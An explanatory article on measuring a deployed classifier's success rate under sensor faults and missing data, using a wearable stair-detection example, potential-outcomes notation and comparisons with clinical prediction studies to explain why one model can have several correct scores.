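# Measuring a deployed classifier's success rate under injected input errors and operational data failures

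## What counts as success, and what can go wrong with the input?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, an email filter sorts messages into spam and ordinary mail, and a smartwatch sorts movement into categories such as walking, cycling and rest. Developers usually build classifiers by machine learning, in which the program derives its rules from labelled examples. They then measure the classifier's success rate, the share of evaluated cases in which its output is correct, usually on a fixed set of test data. Once people use the classifier, its inputs come from live equipment, and some are wrong, late or missing. The success rate then depends on how the evaluator handles those inputs, so one classifier can have several correctly calculated success rates.

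### From the sensor to the action

A deployed classifier is one step in a chain. A sensor takes readings, a link transmits them, preprocessing software cleans and splits them, the classifier computes an output, and a person or machine acts on it.

*HARNode* (Lepold, Röddiger and Beigl, 2025) describes one such chain. Its wearable system distinguishes walking on level ground from approaching a staircase. The intended user is an elderly or mobility-impaired person in an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that has to change its assistance before the foot reaches the first step. Ten people each wore eleven sensor nodes, placed from the feet to the head. Each node measures acceleration, rotation and the surrounding magnetic field every 6 milliseconds, packs 30 readings into a message and sends it over Wi-Fi to a laptop. Software on the laptop aligns the eleven streams by timestamp, interpolates (estimates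 values between neighbouring readings), puts all sensors on a common scale and cuts the result into windows of 25 readings, each overlapping the last by 75%. For each window, it computes summary figures such as the mean and the range. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these figures to label the window "walking" or "towards stairs". With seven of the eleven nodes, it reached about 98% accuracy. The study ended with this output, which in an exoskeleton would then go to the motors.

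The links of the chain interact, since the size of a radio message sets the smallest gap that a lost message can leave in the classifier's input. A window of 25 readings lasts 150 milliseconds, and a message of 30 readings covers 180. Losing one message therefore removes more of a node's data than a whole window holds, and it affects eight or nine overlapping windows.

### Counting successes

Scoring an output requires ground truth, the answer that the evaluator accepts as correct. Lepold and colleagues filmed their participants and labelled the recordings by hand. They defined a stair approach as starting when both legs and feet are parallel just before the final step, and ending just before the foot lands on the first stair (or, going down, drops below the standing foot). That starting point is a choice, and shifting it by a tenth of a second would change the label of two or three windows.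 Ground truth can be much weaker than this. In *LSM-2*, a Google study of wearable data, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) took hypertension and anxiety from participants' self-reports, so a correct prediction for someone with undiagnosed hypertension would count as an error. In daily use there is usually no camera, which makes the live success rate hard to know.

Suppose that an evaluator has 1,000 labelled windows, 100 from stair approaches and 900 from level walking, and that the classifier produces these outputs:

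| Ground truth | Output "towards stairs" | Output "walking" |
|---|---|---|
| Towards stairs (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Walking (900) | 45 | 855 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%. Sensitivity is the share of real stair approaches that the classifier detects, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of level-walking windows that it does not flag as stair approaches, 855 of 900, or 95%.

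Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A category's F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct outputs of that category, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. In this example, F1 is 160 / (160 + 45 + 20), or 71.1%, for stairs and 96.3% for walking, which gives a macro-F1 of 83.7%. A useless program that always outputs "walking" would have 90% accuracy here but a macro-F1 of 47.4%.

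Real systems show the same spread. In *ActivityNarrated* (2026), a study of activity recognition with sensors at 15 body positions, one model had an accuracy of 80.9% and a macro-F1 of 60.8%. With only the right wrist sensor left, the figures were 59.3% and 40.4%. Comparing the accuracy of one condition with the macro-F1 of the other would badly misstate the effect of losing the sensors.

Lepold and colleagues instead balanced the classes by random sampling, so that accuracy would not favour the common one. This is reasonable for comparing sensor positions, but it changes what the accuracy figure means. With equal numbers of both kinds of window, the classifier in the table would have an accuracy of 87.5%. Neither 87.5% nor 93.5% is the accuracy a wearer experiences unless stairs are as common in the wearer's day as in the test.

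### A window, an approach, a day or a person

All of these metrics are based on counting cases, so the evaluator has to define a case. In activity recognition, a case is usually a window of sensor data. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) used windows of about one, five and ten seconds on three standard datasets. Xu and colleagues used whole days (1,440 minutes) for some tasks and single bouts of exercise, averaging 66 minutes, for others. A medical screening programme would normally count patients.

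The same model can score differently depending on whether windows or approaches are counted. Suppose the 100 stair windows in the table come from ten approaches of ten windows each, and the exoskeleton reacts to the first "towards stairs" output. If the 20 missed windows are spread evenly, two to an approach, the system still detects every approach, so its sensitivity per approach is 100%. If they make up two entire approaches, sensitivity per approach falls to 80%, and the user has twice met a staircase without help. A failing sensor spoils neighbouring windows together, so it tends to make the system miss whole approaches, which a window count does not show.

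Counting windows also makes a test look larger than it is. For PAMAP2, one of their datasets, Fan and colleagues held out a single person for the final test, so all of its half-overlapping windows show one person's gait. They did divide the data before cutting it into windows, because otherwise nearly identical stretches of movement could end up in both the training and test sets.

Finally, the unit determines whether fault-free cases exist. None of Xu and colleagues' 1.6 million one-day records was complete. On average, 49% of a day's data was missing, even after the team had discarded days with more than 80% missing. Earlier models of wearable data, as they point out, used windows of a minute or less, so a developer can drop the incomplete windows and test on the complete ones.

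### Value, timing and availability

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by whether they alter the values, timing or availability of the readings. The scheme comes from industrial forecasting, but it fits wearables just as well.

Value faults put a wrong number in the record. Noise is random scatter around the true value, such as that produced by a loose strap that lets the sensor rattle on the wrist. A spike is a brief, extreme reading, for instance from a connector that momentarily loses contact. Drift is an error that moves slowly and steadily in one direction, and ageing of the sensing material is a typical cause. Early drift is hard to see because each reading looks much like the one before. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on faults in smart-home sensors, represents a drifting reading as x[k] + d(k − τ), where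 x[k] is the true reading at step k, τ is the step at which the drift starts, and d is the drift error.

In a timing fault, a value may be correct but belong to another moment. A congested network can delay a message, or two clocks can run at slightly different speeds, so that the data streams drift out of alignment. The microcontroller in the stair-approach system can gain or lose about 300 microseconds a minute, which adds up to 144 milliseconds over an eight-hour battery charge. That is nearly a full window, and the software would then combine a shin movement with a thigh movement from a different part of the step. To prevent this, each node requests the time from the laptop every minute, which keeps the streams within about a millisecond of one another on average.

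Availability faults remove information. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of wearable data, lists the everyday causes: people take devices off, batteries die, sensors malfunction, and some body signals drop out during particular activities. Dropout tied to activities complicates evaluation because it concentrates the gaps in certain categories.

Which data go missing together also depends on the hardware. As Fan and colleagues note, a flat battery removes an entire node, while a broken gyroscope removes one kind of measurement and leaves the others from the same location intact. *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data* (2026) gives figures for the smartwatch of one participant with epilepsy. Whenever heart rate was missing, the interval between beats was missing too, and the stress score was missing in about 99% of cases, because all three derive from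 the same optical sensor. When the accelerometer failed, nearly every channel was missing. Data from one participant's watch are weak evidence for the exact percentages, but in any device, channels that share hardware can fail together. Gaps can also be very short. *Robust Multimodal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition* (2023) reports that the average run of missing data in PAMAP2 is about 31 milliseconds.

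A reading is stuck when the sensor, or the software that reads it, repeats one value for longer than it should, perhaps because a driver has crashed and keeps returning the last value. Sources classify this fault differently. Windmann and colleagues call it an availability fault. *Tureis* groups it with faults in which a sensor delivers incorrect data rather than shutting down. *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations* treats stuck readings as a separate class, alongside delays and offsets. All three classifications are reasonable, because the system keeps receiving values that contain no new information.

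### Wrong values, known gaps and no output

For the score, the cause of a fault often matters less than whether anything in the chain registers it.

A wrong value that looks valid reaches the classifier undetected. Optical heart-rate sensors on the wrist can produce such values. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) lists motion artefacts, which are false signals caused by movement, among the main potential sources of error. According to *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*, the device's software probably locks on to the rhythm of a repeated movement instead of the pulse, giving readings that are too high during walking and too low during typing. A reading of 110 for someone whose heart beats 85 times a minute will pass any check for impossible values. The classifier then produces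 an ordinary output from it, and the evaluator scores that output like any other.

A known gap is different because the system can respond to it. It can fill the gap with an estimate (imputation), work with the remaining sensors, or decline to answer. But the gap has to be marked. Fan and colleagues give their model an availability mask, a table of ones and zeros that records which readings exist. Writing a zero into the gap wouldn't be enough, because preprocessing has rescaled each channel to average zero, so an unmarked zero would look like a normal reading.

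Preprocessing can thus turn a gap into a wrong value, or the reverse. For example, the software behind Xu and colleagues' data deletes readings that are clearly out of range, which replaces wrong values with known gaps. An evaluator who looks only at the model's input will then count fewer wrong values and more gaps than the sensor produced.

A system can also return nothing, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) calls a silent failure. The paper separates failures that trigger a warning from those that do not. It also distinguishes a fault (the cause), an error (the incorrect part of the system's state) and a failure (a deviation from correct service). An error doesn't always lead to a failure. If the head sensor drops out and the leg sensors suffice, the exoskeleton still gets the right output. A case with no usable output is non-evaluable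 and lowers coverage, the share of all cases for which the system gives a usable result. If 50 of 1,000 windows get no output and 900 of the other 950 are correct, the success rate is 94.7% among the answered windows and 90% among all of them.

### Attacks and new users

Two other things can lower a classifier's success rate in use, and tests for sensor faults measure neither.

In an adversarial attack, somebody looks for an input change that will make a particular model fail. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish malicious faults by intent. Heating a memory chip with a hairdryer to get past a security check is malicious, although hot weather might cause similar memory errors. The difference matters for testing because only an attacker searches for the model's weakest point, so a test against attack needs an opponent who adapts to the model. Nurminen, Halvari and colleagues, in *Software Framework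 for Data Fault Injection to Test Machine Learning Systems*, leave out the malicious adversary and corrupt data using a fault model, a set of written rules that describe the typical problems a system is likely to meet.

A classifier may fail when the population it serves changes, even if every sensor works perfectly. For example, a stair classifier trained on people who walk freely may fail for a user with a stiff knee, whose sensor readings are correct but unlike any in the training data. The evaluator needs new recordings, with ground truth, from people like that user, because corrupting the old recordings will not reveal this failure. Injecting an input fault, however, does not change the ground truth. The person was walking towards the stairs whether or not the shin sensor was working, so the evaluator can compare outputs for the same moment with and without the fault.

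### The four evaluation conditions

The score before errors is the success rate on all test cases with their inputs intact. The score without operational failures is the success rate on only the cases with no data failure in operation. For the score after injection, the evaluator corrupts the test inputs and counts the outputs that are still correct. The score under realistic dropouts is the success rate when sensor data go missing as often, for as long and in the same patterns as they do in use.

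## Why can one model have four success rates?

The four conditions differ in which cases the evaluator counts and what input the classifier receives for them. A notation that statisticians use to study the effects of medical treatments and other causes helps separate these two differences. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) describes every unit of study as having two potential responses, one that it would show after the treatment and one that it would show without it. Here the unit is a test case, such as a window of sensor data, and the "treatment" is a sensor dropout.

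### Two outcomes for each case

For each case, let Y(0) be 1 if the classifier's output is correct when the input is intact, and 0 if it is wrong. Let Y(1) be the same measure when the input has a dropout. Let F be 1 if a dropout occurs for that case in use, and 0 if none does.

Each case is then one of four types. The classifier may be right with or without the dropout, perhaps because the remaining sensors carry the same information. It may be right only with the intact input, in which case the dropout causes an error. It may be wrong both times. Or it may be right only after the dropout, for instance because the lost sensor was misleading. This last type is usually rare, but it means a dropout can in principle raise a score.

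In use, each case has only one outcome, Y(F). Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a textbook chapter, calls the rule that selects it the switching equation. With the symbols used here, it is

Y(F) = F × Y(1) + (1 − F) × Y(0).

The first term is zero when F is 0, so the outcome is Y(0), and the second term is zero when F is 1, so the outcome is Y(1).

Write E[ ] for the average over all cases, and put a condition after a vertical bar to restrict the average to the cases that meet it. The four scores are then:

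- Score before errors: E[Y(0)], the average with intact input over all cases, including those that would lose data in use.
- Score without operational failures: E[Y(0) | F = 0], the same average over only the cases with no dropout in use.
- Score after injection into every case: E[Y(1)], the average with a dropout in all cases, however unlikely it would be in use.
- Score under realistic dropouts: E[Y(F)], the average over all cases with whatever input each would have in use.

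Y(1) is not well defined until the evaluator specifies the kind of dropout. Fan and colleagues removed data from Opportunity, a dataset with 113 channels from 19 body-worn sensor nodes, at a missing ratio of 30%. One of their models, a Transformer, lost 1.6 points of macro-F1 when isolated readings were missing and 8.3 points when whole measurement axes were missing. If several kinds of dropout are possible, F needs a value for each kind as well as one for no dropout. E[Y(F)] then averages over these values, with each weighted by how often it occurs in use and evaluated on the cases where it occurs.

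### An invented example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that an evaluator has 10,000 cases with ground truth. In use, 1,000 of them suffer a dropout, and these are also the harder cases. Perhaps the wearers were moving violently, which shook a connector loose and made the activity difficult to recognise. The table shows how many outputs would be correct with each kind of input, ignoring sampling error.

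| | 9,000 cases with no dropout in use | 1,000 cases with a dropout in use | All 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with intact input | 8,550 (95%) | 800 (80%) | 9,350 (93.5%) |
| Correct with a dropout | 6,750 (75%) | 500 (50%) | 7,250 (72.5%) |

The score without operational failures uses only the 9,000 cases, of which the model gets 8,550 right, or 95.0%. The score before errors also includes the other 1,000 cases with their inputs intact, and is 9,350 of 10,000, or 93.5%. Under realistic dropouts, only those 1,000 cases lose their inputs, and the model gets 8,550 + 500 = 9,050 of the 10,000 right, or 90.5%. With a dropout injected into every case, the score is 72.5%.

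Two other figures are also common. An evaluator who knows that a tenth of the cases will have a dropout may inject one into a random tenth of the cases. On average, the classifier then classifies 93.5% of the 9,000 untouched cases and 72.5% of the 1,000 corrupted ones correctly, so the total is 8,415 + 725 = 9,140, or 91.4%. A strict evaluator may instead count every case with a dropout as a failure, regardless of the classifier's output. Only the 8,550 correct cases without a dropout then count as successes, and the score is 85.5%.

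The same model, with the same weights and ground truth, scores anywhere from 72.5% to 95.0%, and all six calculations are correct. The 72.5% figure would be useful to an engineer who wanted to know how much the classifier depends on that sensor, but it would badly mislead a buyer who wanted to know how often the device is right in a normal week.

### Selection and damage

The score under realistic dropouts is 4.5 points below the score without operational failures. A third of that difference is unrelated to lost data.

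Including the 1,000 harder cases, with every input intact, lowers the success rate from 95.0% to 93.5%. This 1.5-point drop is a selection effect, since the only change is which cases are tested. Removing data from 1,000 of the same 10,000 cases lowers the rate further, to 90.5%. This 3.0-point drop is damage from the dropouts, which result in 300 fewer correct outputs.

If p is the share of cases with a dropout in use, the two parts are:

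- Selection = E[Y(0) | F = 0] − E[Y(0)] = p × (E[Y(0) | F = 0] − E[Y(0) | F = 1]) = 0.1 × (95 − 80) = 1.5 points.
- Damage = E[Y(0)] − E[Y(F)] = p × (E[Y(0) | F = 1] − E[Y(1) | F = 1]) = 0.1 × (80 − 50) = 3.0 points.

Selection therefore depends on how much harder the affected cases are even with correct inputs, while damage depends on how far the success rate on those cases falls when their inputs are faulty. For a metric that is not a plain average over cases, such as macro-F1, an evaluator can still subtract one score from the next, but the shortcut with p is no longer exact.

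The split helps people decide whether to buy better hardware. Eliminating every dropout in the example would raise the success rate in use to 93.5%, but not to 95.0%, because the difficult movements would remain.

Selection can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the dropouts mostly occur while wearers sit still and charge their devices, and that sitting still is easy to recognise. Let the 1,000 affected cases have 99% success with intact input and 95% with a dropout, and leave the other 9,000 as before. The score without operational failures is still 95.0%, and the score under realistic dropouts is now also 95.0%. The dropouts lower the success rate by 0.4 points, but a selection of −0.4 points exactly hides this, so an evaluator who compared only these two scores would conclude that dropouts do no harm.

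Comparing the affected cases with the unaffected ones is even worse. In the original example, the classifier is right in 95% of the cases without a dropout and 50% of those with one. The dropouts caused 30 points of this 45-point difference, and the other 15 were there before any data went missing. Causal Inference: The Mixtape gives a fictional medical example in which such a comparison even reverses the direction of the effect. A perfect doctor knows how long each of ten cancer patients would live after surgery or chemotherapy, and always chooses the better treatment. Averaged over all ten, surgery adds 0.6 years compared with chemotherapy. Yet the patients who had surgery live an average of 0.4 years less than those who had chemotherapy, because the doctor's choices made the two groups different.

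### Why a random tenth is not the realistic tenth

The model succeeds on 91.4% of cases when errors are injected into a random tenth of them and on 90.5% under realistic dropouts, although both conditions corrupt 1,000 cases. Even if the dropouts affected harder cases, that alone would not produce a difference, because both scores include all 10,000 cases and therefore the same hard ones.

The success rates under random injection and in real use differ because a dropout does more harm in the cases where it actually occurs. It lowers success by 30 points in those cases, by 20 points in the other 9,000 and by 21 points on average. Statisticians call these three averages the effect on the treated, on the untreated and on everyone. Random injection measures the effect on everyone, so it lowers the 93.5% success rate by 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 points, while real dropouts lower it by 0.1 × 30 = 3.0 points.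 If a dropout lowered success by 20 points in both groups, both rates would be 91.5%, even if the affected cases were as hard as before.

The error grows if the test set contains no difficult cases. A developer who has thrown out all incomplete records is left with the 9,000 complete ones. Injecting dropouts into a random tenth of these gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75%, or 93.0%. This overstates the success rate in use by 2.5 points. The share of dropouts is right and their form may be realistic, but the developer injected them into the wrong cases.

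### The same distinctions in medicine

Medical statisticians have had to separate these conditions because patients' records often have gaps. *The estimation and use of predictions for the assessment of model performance* (Wood, Royston and White, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of performance for models that predict a patient's outcome. "Ideal" performance is what a model achieves if every future patient has complete data, which corresponds to E[Y(0)]. "Pragmatic" performance is what it achieves if some have missing data, as in E[Y(F)]. In simulations based on a trial of 708 people with psychotic illness, pragmatic performance was generally lower.

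Wood and colleagues also treat the method for handling missing values as part of the system under test. An early evaluation of QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk, filled missing values with reference values for the patient's age and sex because QRISK's developers recommended that doctors do the same. Likewise, if a sensor device fills in missing values before classifying, Y(1) is the joint success of the filling method and the classifier, so changing the filling method changes Y(1).

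An evaluator should choose the condition before preparing any data. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, build this choice into their procedure for calculating how many patients a new model needs. They simulate a development dataset and a large target population. If doctors will use the model only on complete records, the researchers delete values from the development data alone. If doctors will also use it on records with gaps, the researchers delete values from the target population too, in the pattern they expect in use. The development data have gaps in both cases, so those gaps do not determine which score is relevant.

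The closest published match to the four conditions comes from diagnostic testing. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) describes several strategies for handling events that interfere with a test, each of which answers a different clinical question. In its example, which uses made-up numbers, 200 patients have a computed tomography (CT) scan for lung cancer, and 40 of them have the disease. Some patients cough during the scan, which can blur the image. The accuracy column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

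| Condition | Strategy in Fierenz and colleagues | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before errors | Hypothetical: nobody coughs | 75% (30 of 40) | 91.9% (147 of 160) | 88.5% |
| Without operational failures | Principal stratum: only patients who do not cough | 75% (12 of 16) | 91.7% (110 of 120) | 89.7% |
| Realistic failures | Diagnostic policy: use the scan as it is | 70% (28 of 40) | 90% (144 of 160) | 86.0% |
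| Every failure counts as wrong | Setback | 30% (12 of 40) | 68.8% (110 of 160) | 61.0% |

(The paper prints the first specificity as 92.88%, but 147 of 160 is 91.9%.)

The first two sensitivities are equal because Fierenz and colleagues assume that coughing is random, so patients who cough would be about as easy to diagnose as the rest if they kept still. The accuracies differ by 1.2 points because 24 of the 40 cancer patients cough, but only 40 of the 160 others do. Leaving out everyone who coughs therefore cuts the share of cancer patients from 20% to 12%, and the scan is right less often about cancer patients than about the others. Selection can thus affect one metric but not another computed from the same patients. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) shows that exclusion leaves sensitivity and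 specificity unbiased if failures depend only on known facts such as disease status.

None of the strategies corresponds to injection into every case. A hospital has little reason to ask all 200 patients to cough during the scan, but software can delete a sensor from every stored recording in seconds. Scores after injection are probably so common in machine learning because injection is this easy, which is not evidence that they describe ordinary use.

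### When the scores agree

If dropouts are rare, three of the four scores are close together. The gap between the score without operational failures and the score under realistic dropouts is p × (E[Y(0) | F = 0] − E[Y(1) | F = 1]), which in the example is 0.1 × (95 − 50) = 4.5 points. Two success rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so if one case in a thousand has a dropout, the gap is at most 0.1 points. The score before errors is also within 0.1 points of the score without operational failures. The score after injection into every case doesn't move closer to the other three, because it doesn't depend on how often dropouts occur. Injection will therefore reveal a fault that makes the classifier useless in one case in a thousand, even though that fault barely changes the success rate in use.

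If dropouts are common but unrelated to difficulty, there is no selection effect, so the score without operational failures equals the score before errors. Whether it is plausible that dropouts are unrelated to difficulty depends on their cause. In the CT example, Fierenz and colleagues regard a scan that ends early because of irregular breathing as informative, since irregular breathing may be a sign of lung disease. A scan that ends because the patient is claustrophobic is not informative in this way. Among sensor faults, a radio failure caused by a neighbour's equipment may have little to do with what the wearer is doing, while a strap slipping during exercise is clearly related to it.

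If dropouts are harmless, meaning that Y(1) equals Y(0) in every case, the scores before errors, after injection, and under realistic dropouts are equal. The score without operational failures may still differ because of selection. If dropouts are also unrelated to difficulty, all four scores are equal, however often dropouts occur.

Dropouts are sometimes nearly harmless. Fan and colleagues compared eight models on clean test data and on data with injected failures, averaging over the types of failure. On PAMAP2, a dataset with sensors at the wrist, chest and ankle, seven of the eight changed by less than one point of macro-F1. One of those seven, HARMamba, rose from 91.3% to 91.5%, but the test data came from a single person, so this is not good evidence that losing data helps. On the Opportunity dataset, the same eight models lost between 2.0 and 6.5 points.

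Whether a fault is harmless depends on the model as well as the fault. All eight models had trained on examples with simulated sensor failures. When Fan and colleagues trained their own model without these examples, its clean score on Opportunity fell by only 1.0 point, to 92.7%, but its loss from injected failures more than doubled, from 2.0 to 4.6 points. Two models with similar clean scores can therefore differ much more after failures are injected.

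At the other extreme, every case has a failure, as in the Google study, where none of the one-day wearable records was complete. E[Y(F)] then equals E[Y(1)], provided that the evaluator injects the same failures that occur in use. The score without operational failures doesn't exist, because there are no cases to average.

### What field data can show

An evaluator who has only recordings from deployment, with ground truth for each case, can compute two of the four scores directly. The score under realistic dropouts is the share of all outputs that were correct, and the score without operational failures is the same share among cases that had no dropout.

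The other two rates cannot be observed, because each depends on outcomes that never happened. The score before errors depends on how the classifier would have done on the 1,000 affected cases with intact input, and the score after injection depends on how it would have done on the other 9,000 with a dropout. Nobody can observe both potential responses of the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference.

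Field data do limit what the scores can be. In the invented example, the evaluator sees 8,550 correct outputs from intact inputs, and the 1,000 unknown outcomes could add between 0 and 1,000 more. The score before errors must therefore lie between 85.5% and 95.5%. Damage, which is this score minus the observed 90.5%, could be anywhere from −5.0 to +5.0 points, so the field data alone do not show whether the dropouts did any harm. If the evaluator assumes that a dropout never turns a wrong output into a right one, damage lies between 0 and 5.0 points, which is still a wide range around the true 3.0. The limits on the score after injection are 5% and 95%, which are nearly useless.

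Classifiers have an advantage over patients here because an evaluator can run them again. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch can be fairly confident of what the light does in both positions, as long as the light behaves the same way each time and earlier flicks don't affect later ones. A classifier with fixed weights and no random element meets the first requirement. It meets the second only if it carries nothing over from one case to the next. If it retains information from previous windows, a dropout in one window can change the output for the following ones, so the evaluator has to restart it and replay the whole recording for each test condition.

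An evaluator can delete readings from the 9,000 intact recordings and rerun the classifier to get the missing outcomes for the score after injection. But the other 1,000 recordings lack readings that were never stored, so the score before errors is harder to recover unless a second copy of the data exists, for example because the sensor node saved its readings locally while the radio link was down. Even then, rerunning the classifier shows only what it would have output. In an exoskeleton, a different output would have changed how the motors moved the leg, and therefore the readings that followed.

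Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods across the Stages of Producing Clinical Prediction Models*, ran into this limit with real patients. In their simulations, they generated complete data and saved a copy before deleting values, so they could calculate a model's performance on complete inputs. Filling the gaps afterwards was not a dependable substitute for the saved copy, because when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, none of the methods they tried recovered that performance without bias. They then studied the records of 6,600 people who had undergone lung surgery, 1,208 of whom lacked a measurement of how well their lungs transfer gas. No complete version of these records existed, so they had to leave the performance on complete inputs out of that part of the study.

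## How clean is the score before errors?

The score before errors is often just the score before the evaluator adds any, so it may not measure performance on intact inputs. The recordings may already contain faults, or may have had faults that preprocessing repaired.

Opportunity, the activity dataset with 19 body-worn sensor nodes, has many gaps in its original recordings. In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues followed common practice and filled these gaps by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the readings on either side of a gap. Their "clean" score was measured on these repaired data. A straight line only crudely approximates arm movement, and a live device can't draw it until the gap has ended.

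Two injection tests that could both be labelled "30% missing" may also remove different amounts of data, depending on how they treat readings that were already missing. Suppose that 20% of the readings are already missing. In Fan and colleagues' scheme, a reading remains available only if it was recorded and is not among the random 30% that the evaluator deletes. That leaves 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the readings, so 44% are missing. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) counts existing gaps towards the target, so reaching 30% would require deleting only another 10% of all values.

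### Keeping the recorded gaps

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues kept Opportunity's native gaps, marked them as missing and retrained every model. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent, and some entries are calculated from the published scores and losses. For comparison, the last column shows how much each model lost, on average across failure types, when the researchers injected failures into the interpolated data.

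| Model | Gaps interpolated | Gaps kept | Loss from keeping gaps | Loss from injected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCSTN (Fan and colleagues' own) | 93.7 | 91.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| HARMamba | 91.0 | 87.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| BRITS | 90.2 | 87.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| GRU-D | 90.0 | 86.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| SAITS | 87.4 | 81.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| DeepConvLSTM | 83.6 | 77.2 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

For five of these six models, the treatment of the native gaps changed the score more than the injected failures did. It also widened MCSTN's lead over HARMamba from 2.7 to 4.1 points. A method for missing data did not guarantee a small loss. BRITS and SAITS both fill gaps with estimates and pass the result to the same kind of classifier, but SAITS lost twice as much.

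Because of the retraining, each row compares two different trained models, so the drop in score combines the effects of training on data with gaps and being tested on it. It does not show how a model trained on interpolated data would perform if someone switched off interpolation during use. It is also unknown how far either score is from the score on intact inputs, because nobody knows what the missing readings would have been. The test recordings came from only two people, so the size of MCSTN's lead is less certain than the general finding that interpolation raised the scores.

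### Clean and faulty data in training and testing

Training data and test data can each be clean or faulty, which gives four combinations:

| | Clean test data | Faulty test data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean training data** | The score before errors | The score after injection, for a model that has not met the faults before |
| **Faulty training data** | How well a model trained on faulty data does when its inputs in use are intact | How well a model does when faults occur both in training and in use |

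The top row compares the same model on different inputs, so the difference is the effect of faulty inputs on a deployed classifier. The left column compares different models on the same test, which shows whether developers should clean their training data. The native-gap experiment made the diagonal comparison, between training and testing on repaired data and training and testing on data with gaps.

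Fan and colleagues trained all the models in their main experiments on simulated failures, so strictly speaking even the "clean" scores belong in the bottom left cell. Such training is a sensible way to build a robust classifier, but it means the baseline measures a model that was already trained on faults.

Budach and colleagues measured how much the position in this grid matters. They tested five kinds of classifier on three data tables, the largest covering 7,032 customers of a telecommunications company. To simulate missing values, they replaced random entries with a placeholder outside the normal range, such as −1 for age. They raised the missing share in steps of 10 percentage points and averaged five runs at each step.

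When only the training data had gaps, F1 usually fell slightly. The exception was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates categories with a boundary, which did much worse on the telecommunications data once more than half the values were missing. When only the test data had gaps, F1 fell faster and ended below that of a program that always outputs the most common category. Gaps in both did less harm than gaps in the test data alone, probably because a model trained on data with gaps can learn that the placeholder −1 means an unknown age, while a model trained without the placeholder treats it as an ordinary number.

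These results suggest that a frozen model could lose more from Opportunity's native gaps than the retrained models did. This is uncertain because Fan and colleagues trained their models on simulated gaps and gave some of them an explicit mask.

### What cleaning does to a test set

Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *CleanML*, used the same grid to study the opposite process, removing errors from data. They applied automatic cleaning tools to 14 real datasets and trained seven kinds of classifier. For each comparison, they split the data into training and test sets 20 different ways and used a statistical test to decide whether cleaning had helped, harmed or made no clear difference.

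For missing values, they could not fill in the whole grid because their classifiers did not accept incomplete records. They instead treated deleting the incomplete records as the "dirty" option and imputing the missing values as the "clean" one, and compared only the effects on training. Imputation gave better results than deletion in 49% of 294 comparisons and worse in 24%. If a model accepts an availability mask, an evaluator can test it in all four cells.

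The effect of cleaning differed most between training and test data when the errors were wrong labels. Cleaning the training labels improved the score in 19% of comparisons, while cleaning the test labels improved it in 75%. A wrong training label affects the score only through what the model learns, but a wrong test label makes a correct output count as an error, so correcting it raises the score without changing any output. That gain doesn't measure how well the classifier handles bad sensor readings.

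Li and colleagues created most of these wrong labels by flipping 5% of the labels in one or more categories. On Clothing, the only dataset with naturally occurring label errors, automatic cleaning made the score worse in 9 of 14 comparisons, and correction by people gave better results. A "cleaned" test set may therefore still contain wrong labels, including some that the cleaning introduced.

What counts as clean can also depend on an arbitrary rule. Li and colleagues used several rules to find outliers, values far from the rest, and then replaced them. Cleaning improved the score in 8% of comparisons when the rule marked values more than three standard deviations from the mean. It improved the score in 59% when the rule marked values far outside the middle half of the data, which found many more outliers. Two evaluators could therefore start with the same file and both report a score on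 clean data, but test different inputs. For a sensor, such a rule could also delete a correct reading from an unusually violent movement.

Errors shared by training and test data can be especially misleading. When Budach and colleagues replaced labels in both sets, F1 fell at first but rose again once the share of wrong labels passed a certain point (half, for a task with two categories). If every label in a two-category task is reversed in both sets, a classifier can learn the reversed labels and score well while giving the wrong answer every time. A high score in the bottom right cell therefore means the classifier is performing well only if the ground truth is correct.

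### Errors in the training data alone

A robustness figure may describe damage to the training data only. Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, corrupts between 20% and 80% of the values in one or more columns of the training data, trains a new model at each level and scores every model on the same uncorrupted test set. The profile includes the direction of the change, its slope over different ranges of corruption and its average size. The average size is

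(average score over the corruption range − baseline score) / baseline score,

so −0.10 means that corruption cost the model an average of 10% of its baseline score.

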